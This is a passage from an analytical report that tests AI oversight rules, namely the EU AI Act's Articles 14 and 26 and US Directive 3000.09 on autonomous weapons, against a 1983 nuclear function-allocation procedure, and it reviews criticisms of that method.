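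The Court of Justice ruled on a less obvious arrangement in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied lenders with scores predicting how likely people were to repay. After a lender refused her a loan because of a poor score, a person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA revealed only its general method and argued that its customers made the decisions. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection between the agency that calculates the score and the lender that uses it.

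In function allocation terms, the Court looked at who performed the function in practice and disregarded the label. A lender's employee may sign every refusal while the score determines nearly all of them. The ruling did not specify how much reliance on the score is too much, and it concerned the agency's score, so it does not settle when a bank's own reviewer is doing enough. But it does give courts a reason to examine what reviewers change. In the IAPP article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the AI researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning oversight under the AI Act can look to the GDPR for guidance.

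### The Articles against the nuclear questions

The Act gives uneven answers to the questions that the 1983 procedure asks about mandatory human performance.

| Question | General oversight rule | Two-person rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must a person be involved? | Yes, as an overseer | Yes, at least two people |
| In which function, and at what step? | The provider chooses, and the deployer organises the work | Verifying an identification, before anyone acts on it |
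| Can the person do it? | Requires enabling design, competence and training, but no stated test of the overseer's performance | Requires competence and training, but no stated test of the reviewers' performance |
| What if nobody can? | No specific procedure | Without two confirmations, the deployer may not act |

The Act's answer to the first question covers whole systems, whereas nuclear engineers answer it for each function. Loan software might collect documents, estimate income, calculate a score, reject the application and write a letter explaining why. Requiring people to oversee the system does not determine which of these steps most needs a person. Paragraph 2's aim of protecting fundamental rights offers some guidance, since reviewing the letter's grammar would do little to protect them. But the provider makes the choice without an independent chair like the nuclear panel's, and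 may assign to people whatever it found hard to automate.

Annex IV of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs. Providers could record evidence in this assessment, but Annex IV does not expressly require trials with the people who will carry out the measures. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, providers also assess their own compliance without an outside body.

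A bank could have every software control that Article 14 lists and an officer with the competence, training and authority that Article 26 names, yet give that officer too little time to review the AI's decisions. Suppose the AI recommends rejecting 100 applications a day, and this one officer must approve each rejection. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, the officer can carefully review only 28 applications in a seven-hour day. By the nuclear standard, the bank could not count on the officer to catch the AI's errors. A regulator could still object that the oversight is not effective or that the officer lacks support, but would first have to discover that the officer has too little time.

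An engineer following the nuclear procedure would have found this problem during the design. The bank could hire three more officers. It could instead split the function, so that officers decide borderline cases and the AI rejects applicants who clearly fail a published rule. Those rejections would be solely automated, so the bank would need one of the GDPR's exceptions. Or it could limit the AI to approving loans and passing every other application to an officer without a recommendation. The bank would then need even more officers, since they would have to decide every possible rejection from scratch.

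If nobody can effectively oversee a high-risk system, it does not comply with paragraph 1, and the provider may not lawfully put it on the market. In principle this is as strict as the nuclear rule, but only the nuclear procedure requires designers to check whether people can do the task and tells them what to do next. The Act's two-person rule has a clearer default because the deployer may not act without two confirmations. This protects people if the reviewers admit that they cannot tell whether two faces match, but not if they confirm the match anyway.

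### Dates, guidelines and the draft standard

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as loan software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of EU product law. According to the Omnibus, the main reasons for the delay were that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change.

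The rules will apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using unchanged loan software released in early 2027 without meeting the Act's oversight duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. Separate guidelines on the requirements are to follow, and the European Parliament and Council require those to cover Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), has published its own guide to human oversight, which is provisional until European standards are ready.

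AESIA's guide lists the European standard on human oversight as prEN 18229-1, a draft meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft with that number, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, now covers only logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. Human oversight has moved to prEN 18229-3. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October.

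The new draft addresses several questions that Article 14 leaves open. It has clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overloaded overseers, and on cases where real-time human intervention is, in DIN's wording, technically infeasible. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, not just awareness of it. The draft divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. Prior approval is not among these categories, but for remote biometric identification the draft has clauses on technically preventing unreviewed identifications and keeping reviewers independent.

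If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. They will not have to use it, and the text may change before it is cited. The standard will help deployers less. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British edition, describes it as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. For example, a software company could test its interface carefully and still sell the software to a bank that gives each officer four minutes per application.

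### Criticism and the case for general wording

*Human oversight of AI systems*, an *In Principle* article by practising lawyers, criticises the Act for being clearer about its aims than about anyone's duties, particularly those of organisations that use AI. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that paragraph 4 makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the system's design and on working conditions. They also doubt that authorities could easily enforce a duty that concerns people's awareness. They propose that standards should draw on current research into automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable for the bias.

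Ben Green (2022) raises a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Green would instead require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. British nuclear inspectors expect very similar substantiation. Experiments are needed to find out how often overseers fail, because the wording of a law cannot show it.

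There is a good case for keeping Article 14 general, because it has to cover exam scoring, border checks and surgical equipment, and no single point of approval would suit them all. A rule that required a person to approve every output would be easy to check, but it could produce thousands of hurried approvals. It could also be dangerous where a machine must act faster than a person can. Standards can be more specific than a regulation and are easier to revise. The nuclear method also relies on judgment rather than a formula.

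This argument justifies leaving the choice of function and step to providers and deployers, who know more about the system and the workplace than legislators do, but not leaving out the evidence. British nuclear guidance is also general, yet it requires evidence. The EU could do the same without adding any compulsory approvals, by requiring the provider to test whether typical overseers catch the system's errors and the deployer to show that its own staff have enough time to catch them.

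## "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in US weapons policy tested against the method

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems with an exclusively military purpose. In the United States, the main policy on weapons that can choose their own targets is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is an internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

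The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons with autonomous functions so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

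The revision changed the policy less than the added pages suggest. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) notes that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles and a flowchart of the approval process. It still did not forbid anyone to develop or deploy autonomous weapons.

### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how advanced the technology is. Suppose an army sends an armed drone to destroy enemy tanks.

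| Kind of weapon | Definition in the directive | The tank drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | The operator picks out a tank on a screen, and the drone follows and strikes it |
| Autonomous | Can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | The drone searches an area and attacks the tanks it finds |
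| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage | The drone searches and attacks in the same way, but an operator watches and can call it off |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the human as in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for supervised autonomous weapons, and out of the loop for autonomous weapons without such supervision.

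A semi-autonomous weapon may still do much of the choosing. It can find possible targets, identify them and show them to the operator, provided the operator keeps control of the selection. An operator who always accepts the machine's first suggestion still formally selects the target, much as a lender's employee may sign refusals that a credit score has already determined.

The definition is stricter about what an operator can select. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. If an operator tells the drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone selects the targets, so it is an autonomous weapon.

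The classification also depends on how people intend to use the weapon. The directive treats homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that the missile will detect only the targets the operator selected. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of acting fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones only because of doctrine. Target selection for these weapons stays allocated to a person only as long as crews follow that doctrine. The directive addresses this risk by forbidding commanders to use a weapon outside its approved category without a new approval.

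### Reviews, tests and exemptions

Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second.

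In the first review, officials mostly check the design and the plans. The design must let people exercise appropriate judgment and account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target, and plans for testing must be in place. By the second review, the weapon's controls, training and doctrine must "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate judgment, and tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. These reviews require prior approval of the weapon, but not of each attack.

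The directive requires testing for every weapon it covers, including semi-autonomous ones. Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and try to defeat the weapon. The weapon must complete each attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment.

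Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against time-critical or saturation attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

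A saturation attack sends more missiles or drones than the defenders can deal with one at a time. If a dozen missiles approach a ship, the crew cannot study each one and approve each shot. The 1983 nuclear procedure would make automation mandatory in this case because people cannot perform the function fast enough. The directive similarly lets the ship's weapons fire by themselves while an operator supervises.

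This is a reasonable allocation, but it exempts from senior review some of the weapons whose operators have the least time to step in. The exemptions for supervised defence cover only attacks on equipment (materiel), but those attacks can still kill people because equipment includes crewed aircraft. US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still go through testing and the ordinary approval process, and the department's guidance must also require a written record of why each weapon qualifies for its exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

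### The official meaning of "appropriate"

A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions in one weapon. Judgment over the use of force means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and it does not require manual control. A commander who sends the tank drone into a particular valley for half an hour has exercised judgment in this sense, even if nobody sees the tanks before the drone strikes them.

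Many critics of autonomous weapons want states to require "meaningful human control" instead. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it usually means that someone should understand and control an attack well enough to prevent a mistake and answer for the result. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses it as one of several safeguards, along with limits on a weapon's design and oversight throughout its life.

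The two phrases differ most in timing. Human judgment can end when the commander launches the drone, whereas control suggests that somebody can still affect what happens, or has at least restricted the drone so tightly that little can go wrong. Neither phrase specifies how much judgment or control is enough. Replacing "appropriate" with "meaningful" would probably rule out some weapons that the directive allows, but officials would still have to decide what "meaningful" meant for each weapon.

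The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the US government does not support. In November 2026 states were due to meet in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) urged them to act in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, arguing that existing international law governs human decisions and does not cover attacks in which AI picks the target. The article describes ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier.

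US policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This is a mandatory allocation on policy grounds. It identifies the decision and who makes it, and it has no exemption for attacks that leave little time. The nuclear method's next step, checking whether the person can do the job, would still be necessary, because the commitment does not show that a president could decide well in the few minutes a missile warning might allow.

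### Judgment at design, planning and engagement

"Human judgment over the use of force" is not a function in the nuclear method's sense, because it already specifies that a human does the work and it covers many separate decisions. For the tank drone, a person or a machine must decide what counts as a tank, where and when to search, and which tank to attack. People can exercise judgment over any of these decisions, at different stages.

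At the design stage, engineers write the rule for which shapes and heat patterns the drone will treat as a tank, but the drone still selects the tank it attacks. A weapons maker could borrow Pulliam and colleagues' argument about automatic safety features to claim that every autonomous weapon is under human judgment, even though people judged only the rule and not any particular attack.

At the planning stage, the commander decides to send the drone to a certain valley at a certain time, which is a standing instruction to attack whatever the drone recognises as a tank there. This decision can come close to selecting the targets if very little can change before the strike. Suppose the commander knows that the only vehicles in the valley are four enemy tanks, and the drone will strike within 30 seconds. A civilian truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could cover only 500 metres in that time.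 If the drone searches for half an hour, the truck could arrive from 30 kilometres away, and the commander's knowledge of the valley would be out of date. A planning decision should therefore count as target selection only if there is good evidence that nothing else resembling a tank could enter the area before the strike.

At the engagement stage, an operator looks at a particular tank and selects it, or approves the drone's choice. This allocates target selection to a person. The nuclear standard also requires that the operator be able to do the task, which takes a picture clear enough to tell a tank from a bus, a working radio link and enough time. An operator handling ten drones at once may not have any of these for long.

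Different documents would be needed to show that a person had really performed each function.

| Stage | What a person decides | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | What the weapon may treat as a target | The criteria, the name of whoever approved them, and test results that include vehicles resembling tanks |
| Planning | Where, when and against what to use it | An order with limits on area and time, the age of the intelligence behind it, and an estimate of who else might enter the area |
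| Engagement | Whether to attack this target | A log of what the operator saw, how long the operator had and what the operator chose, plus trials showing that operators reject wrong targets |

The engagement stage would require trials as well as a log. A log could show that an operator took four seconds to approve a target, but only trials could show whether four seconds is long enough to notice a mistake.

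The directive is stricter than the AI Act's general oversight rule on whether people can do the job. Senior officials must see a demonstration that the weapon's controls and training allow appropriate judgment, which resembles the substantiation that British nuclear inspectors expect. The definition of a supervised weapon also implies a time limit, because the operator must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the operator cannot do this, the weapon is not operator-supervised and does not qualify for the exemptions for supervised defence.

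The directive also specifies what a weapon should do when it cannot stay within its limits. A drone that can't finish an attack within the intended area must give up or consult its operator, and if the enemy has jammed the radio link, it can only give up. But the directive does not require developers to state which decisions people will make, or at which stage. A developer could show that commanders exercise judgment when they plan a mission, and the officials would have to decide whether that was appropriate without a published standard to judge it by.

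### Whether the department follows its own rules

Written rules are weak evidence of what a defence department does. Price and the other developers of the 1983 nuclear procedure had found no orderly allocation of functions in the US defence projects they reviewed, although regulations required it. The finding is more than forty years old and covers only those projects, so it cannot show how weapons programmes work today. But it does make it unsafe to assume that engineers allocate functions properly just because a regulation requires it.

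Recent evidence gives some reason for the same caution. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review set up by the 2012 directive. Perhaps no weapon had needed review, or the reviews were secret. At a briefing in January 2023, a defence official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had been reviewed, saying he could not comment on individual systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether no weapon has needed review or the requirement has not been followed.

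*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that the department's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. The auditors surveyed projects that included weapons for recognising targets. The guidelines cover more than function allocation, so this is not the same finding as in the 1980s, but it shows the same kind of gap between a rule and its use.

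A law now requires the department to report to Congress each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Another requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI laws and policies, each notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver should last. These reports can show whether the reviews happen, but neither requirement mentions evidence that operators catch mistakes.

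### The events of 2026

By March 2026 the department, which the government now also calls the Department of War, was in a dispute over autonomous weapons with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. The dispute, which became a legal battle, was partly about whether the seller or the government may decide how the armed forces use a commercial AI model.

President Trump addressed that question on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on or prevent its use. It also orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless a waiver applies. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says observers largely consider the contract rule a response to the Anthropic dispute.

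In function allocation terms, the memorandum takes the power to stop an AI system away from its supplier. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI use lawful. It also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is closer to keeping a human on the loop than to requiring human approval before the system acts.

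The memorandum also gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of it. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June with concerns about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

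Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee had drafted its own rules in its version of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail. Weapons would have to let a human operator supervise them and intervene or stop them, and have a fail-safe that permits manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

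These provisions would supply much of the evidence that the directive does not require. Near misses are especially useful because they can show, before anyone dies, that an operator has too little time to decide. But the draft would not set a minimum decision time, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The test office that would check the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, so the allocation could depend on tests that the office could not afford.

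The draft would also prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Another Senate bill proposed banning AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the draft would not. A president could therefore make the final decision from a list of targets that an AI had drawn up.

Congress had not settled the annual defence bill by early December. The Washington Sun reported that month that lawmakers were still considering what to add about AI chip exports. The committee's rules on autonomous weapons were therefore still proposals that Congress could change or drop.

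In late June, reports also appeared that the armed forces had revised their doctrine for selecting targets. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), an article in Chinese by a Russian state outlet, relays Western press reports about an internal document. According to the article, people initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The article adds that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. If this account is accurate, the doctrine describes a possible shift of some decisions from a human in the loop to a human on the loop but does not yet order it.

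Researchers also disagreed about what a new directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, published in July by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon mainly to drones and missiles. The software that commands them can combine sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike, and CSIS wants the definition to include it. The nuclear method supports that view, because choosing a target is the same function whatever equipment performs it. If an operator approves each drone's attack from a list that the software has compiled and ranked, a review of the drone alone would miss the more important choice.

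The department does not appear to have published a revised or replacement directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have finished one without making it public. The law requires the department to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but those notices may not be public either. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version.

Other plans moved faster. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by October 2027. In November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled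 counter-drone guidance*). These records are useful because a slow approval can leave a base undefended. But to judge whether approvals were too slow or too quick, the department would also need to record the mistakes that hurried approvals caused.

### Flexibility and the charge that nobody can check the phrase

Commanders have good reasons to want a flexible rule. If every shot needed an operator's approval, a ship could lose its defence against a saturation attack, and a drone couldn't fire while the enemy was jamming its radio link. A weapon hunting submarines in an empty stretch of ocean also poses less danger to civilians than an equally autonomous weapon in a city. The US government argued in another 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, requiring approval could make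 its attacks less accurate or more dangerous to civilians.

Critics reply that a phrase covering all these cases cannot rule anything out. The Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, and Human Rights Watch considers the whole directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Suppose an auditor finds that operators of the tank drone never see its targets. The developer can answer that the commander exercised the appropriate level of judgment by choosing the valley, and the auditor can cite nothing in the directive to dispute that.

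The criticism is right about the phrase but not about the directive as a whole. An auditor can check whether senior officials approved a weapon, whether operators received their training and whether the weapon stops when it leaves its permitted area. These requirements limit what a developer can do even if nobody defines "appropriate".

The department could keep the flexibility and make the phrase easier to check. For each weapon, the developer would record which decisions people make, at which stage, how much time they have, and how often they caught wrong targets in trials. The level of judgment could still differ between a ship's defences and a drone over a city. Some of these details would help an enemy, so the department would have good reason to keep them secret. But Congress already accepts classified annexes to waiver notices and could receive these records the same way.

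## Arguments and reviews on whether the method can carry over to AI

Function allocation had critics long before anyone proposed it for AI. Most attacked the Fitts list, but some of their arguments also count against the 1983 procedure. An objection that holds for a pump controller, whose behaviour engineers specify in advance, probably applies at least as strongly to an AI agent.

### Whether people and machines can be compared

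In 1963 Jordan objected to comparing people with machines. According to de Winter and Dodou, Jordan accepted the facts in every version of the Fitts list but worried about their consequences. To compare a clerk with a machine, a designer has to describe the clerk's work in terms that suit machines, such as speed and error rate. Once the work is described that precisely, engineers can usually build a machine that does it better, so designers who rely on the comparison tend to remove people from the system. Critics in this tradition want designers to combine people and machines so that each supplies what the other lacks.

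*The ironies of human factors* (2025) also criticizes how engineers, after comparing people with machines, tried to make people work as reliably as machines through training, design and automation. A payments office that rates its clerk by approvals per hour is doing something similar, and the clerk will probably put speed ahead of careful checking.

Reason (1987) framed the problem as a paradox: a machine should do any task that designers can describe exactly, but tasks they cannot describe exactly need a person's flexibility. The second half no longer holds, because a machine learning model can learn from examples to flag suspicious invoices even though nobody can write down exactly what makes an invoice suspicious. Without that description, however, testers have no complete account of correct behaviour to test the model against. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*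 (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, observes that developers are likely to consider AI mainly where a full specification is already hard to write. If they could write one, conventional software would usually be the better choice.

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list on two grounds. First, it does not reduce people to machines, because it credits them with abilities such as judgment and inductive reasoning, which Fitts and his colleagues did not think anyone could describe mechanically. Second, the principle that people and machines should complement each other is attractive but gives designers no way to decide whether to automate a particular function. The first defence is weaker now because machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, as de Winter and Dodou acknowledge. The second still holds, because anyone drafting an approval rule needs an answer for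 each function.

The 1983 procedure is partly consistent with Jordan's position, because it assumes that people and machines will share many functions. But its decision matrix rates the person and the machine separately and doesn't rate them working together. A clerk who uses an AI to check invoices may catch more forgeries than either would alone, or may trust the AI and catch fewer. A panel that applied Jordan's position would also rate the pair.

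### Whether designers allocate functions at all

Fuld, writing from nuclear practice in 1993 and 2000, argued that designers do not allocate functions the way the methods describe. De Winter and Dodou quote Fuld as calling function allocation "a useful theory but not a practical method".

The disorderly defence projects of the early 1980s and the shortage of public examples of the 1983 procedure in use support Fuld. Against this, de Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, in which the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique, though consulting a list is very different from putting several hundred functions through a 25-step process.

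De Winter and Dodou answer Fuld by treating the Fitts list as a scientific theory. They say its purpose is to explain or predict allocations that people have already made, and that engineers should not use it to guide their decisions. This defense of the list does not support using it to write rules, because a theory can correctly predict that companies will automate routine payments without showing that they should.

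Fuld's objection is probably stronger for AI than for reactors. A company often buys a general-purpose model first and looks for uses afterwards, so nobody starts with a list of unallocated functions. The procedure can still serve as an audit. The auditor starts from the product, lists what it decides and what it leaves to people, and asks whether those people can do their part. After Three Mile Island, NRC guidance recommended something like this for plants already in operation. An audit can expose an approval step that no clerk could perform properly, but by then the company has signed a contract and may be unable to change the software.

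### Whether automation leaves the rest of the work unchanged

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that a machine cannot take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. They say automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a method for deciding only who does what misses automation's main effects. They would ask instead how people and machines can get along.

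In the payments example, the clerk typed in every invoice before the AI was introduced, and so learned what each supplier usually charged. Now the AI drafts the payments and the clerk reviews them. The job description still includes "Check the amount", but after a year or two the clerk no longer remembers the usual charges well enough for the check to be useful. A trial held in the AI's first week would therefore overstate how many errors the clerk will catch later.

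Other researchers doubted that Dekker and Woods had offered a usable alternative. De Winter and Dodou report that Lintern replied that people who abandon function allocation can't expect engineers to listen, and that Sheridan replied that human-machine cooperation still lacks a workable definition. De Winter and Dodou also point out that Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their skill.

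The 1983 procedure already addresses much of the objection, since the panel can give work back to people to keep them aware of what the plant is doing. The procedure's weakness is that the panel tests the allocation before anyone has had time to adapt to it.

Adelard warns that new training data or a new training process can alter an AI model's behaviour in ways nobody can feasibly predict, adding some errors and removing others. A clerk may learn over several months that the AI tends to misread handwritten totals, but after an update the AI may read the totals correctly and start confusing two suppliers with similar names. Evidence that the clerk catches errors therefore applies to only one version of the model, and the company would have to test the clerk again after a significant update.

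Some later work has moved towards Dekker and Woods's view. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) describes a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring trade-offs between alternative arrangements. The paper also argues that methods should cover ethics and cooperation as well as who does what. These points justify adding questions to the procedure, but not dropping the original question of who does what, because a law that requires approval still has to specify who approves what.

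### The US regulator's literature review

The NRC's guidance still rests on work from the early 1980s, so the agency checked whether later research had superseded it. Its review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, came out on 31 December 2025. The reviewers searched three databases for 64 terms and found 8,729 records after removing duplicates. They cut these to 2,088 by reading titles, to 638 by reading abstracts and to 164 by skimming the full texts. The final set contained 123 sources, including some found through reference lists. Because subjects such as function allocation are so large, the reviewers had set aside the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 and relied on the reference lists to recover what this missed.

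Dickerson classifies about 39% of the sources as qualitative, 24% as quantitative, 27% as mixed and the remaining 10% as none of these. The quantitative methods were not significantly newer than the others. Some forty years after the 1983 procedure, the field still has not replaced expert judgment with measurement. Jamieson and Skraaning note that in 1951 Fitts and colleagues had already called for research to quantify human performance.

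Of the 123 sources, 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop, in the looser sense of knowing what the automation is doing. All 111 favoured dynamic allocation, in which tasks move between person and machine during the work, over a fixed division. In one study of an assembly job, software first divided the tasks between a person and a robot based on the demands of each task, then tracked the person's speed and errors. If the person slowed down or made too many mistakes, the robot took on more tasks until the person recovered. Most of the papers favoured letting the human control when the automation takes over, partly to avoid surprising people.

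All 111 papers supported dynamic allocation, but the reviewers only counted them and did not combine their results to estimate how many errors it prevents. Many of the papers also share a framework. Of the review's sources, 112 discussed levels of automation, which are scales running from fully manual to fully automatic. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied such scales, agree with another researcher, Kaber, that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

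Dynamic allocation is also hard to combine with prior approval. In the payments office, the AI could take over data entry when the clerk is busy and hand some back on quiet days. It could not take over the approvals, because the approval rule would then lapse on the busiest days, when a forged invoice is easiest to miss. A company can reassign the tasks surrounding an approval, but if the law requires the approval itself, a person must still give it.

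The papers overwhelmingly recommended a moderate level of automation. That level covers both a human in the loop and a human on the loop, so the recommendation does not help a legislator choose between them.

The reviewers see who has the authority to decide as the only difference between agentic AI and the advanced automation in their sources. Under dynamic allocation, a machine may do everything that leads up to a decision, and a person then decides based on an understanding of what the machine has done. This works if there is only one decision and it comes at the end. An agent that chooses which emails to read, which supplier record to trust and which total to question has made several decisions before a clerk sees a draft payment, and the clerk may have no practical way to reconstruct them.

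### Whether people should decide because machines lack judgment

Nearly all the papers on keeping people in the loop hold that people should keep the authority to decide, and that in high-risk work only people should have it. The reviewers attribute this to the limits of current machines, which in their view cannot yet develop and exercise judgment and expertise. As a claim about AI in general, this is hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they write that some AI now rivals or exceeds people at tasks once considered uniquely human, and that the old comparison of human and machine strengths may no longer have a role.

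The most recent of these sources is from 2024. By late 2026, AI systems were doing mathematical research and long programming projects that required them to choose an approach, notice when it was failing and try another. Most people would call that judgment if a person did it. A rule that reserves decisions for people because machines lack judgment therefore relies on a premise that is already false for some functions and will probably become false for more.

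A better argument for keeping people in charge is that nobody can yet show how reliable an AI's judgment is in a particular job. Bye (2026) observes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. An office that handles 10,000 invoices a year would have 600 mistakes a year at 94% accuracy and about one a century at the nuclear rate. A payments office does not need nuclear reliability, but it does need to know which of these two levels its AI is closer to.

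The person has to meet the same standard as the AI. If trials showed that the AI caught 97% of forged invoices and the clerk 90%, doubts about the AI would be a reason to prefer the clerk only if the trials had left out the kinds of forgery that fool the AI.

Nuclear practice also gives no support to the rule that only people should make high-risk decisions. In the NRC reviewers' example, a tube ruptures in a steam generator. The reactor normally shuts down automatically, and the operator shuts it down only if the automatic system fails. Engineers trust the automatic shutdown because they can specify it, test it and back it up. They cannot do the same for most uses of a language model. For now, this reasoning often leads to the same allocation as the argument about judgment, but the allocation can change one function at a time as evidence comes in.

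### What nuclear regulators have published about AI

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, ONR and the NRC set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. It sorts AI systems into four regions by how much autonomy they have and how much a failure would matter.

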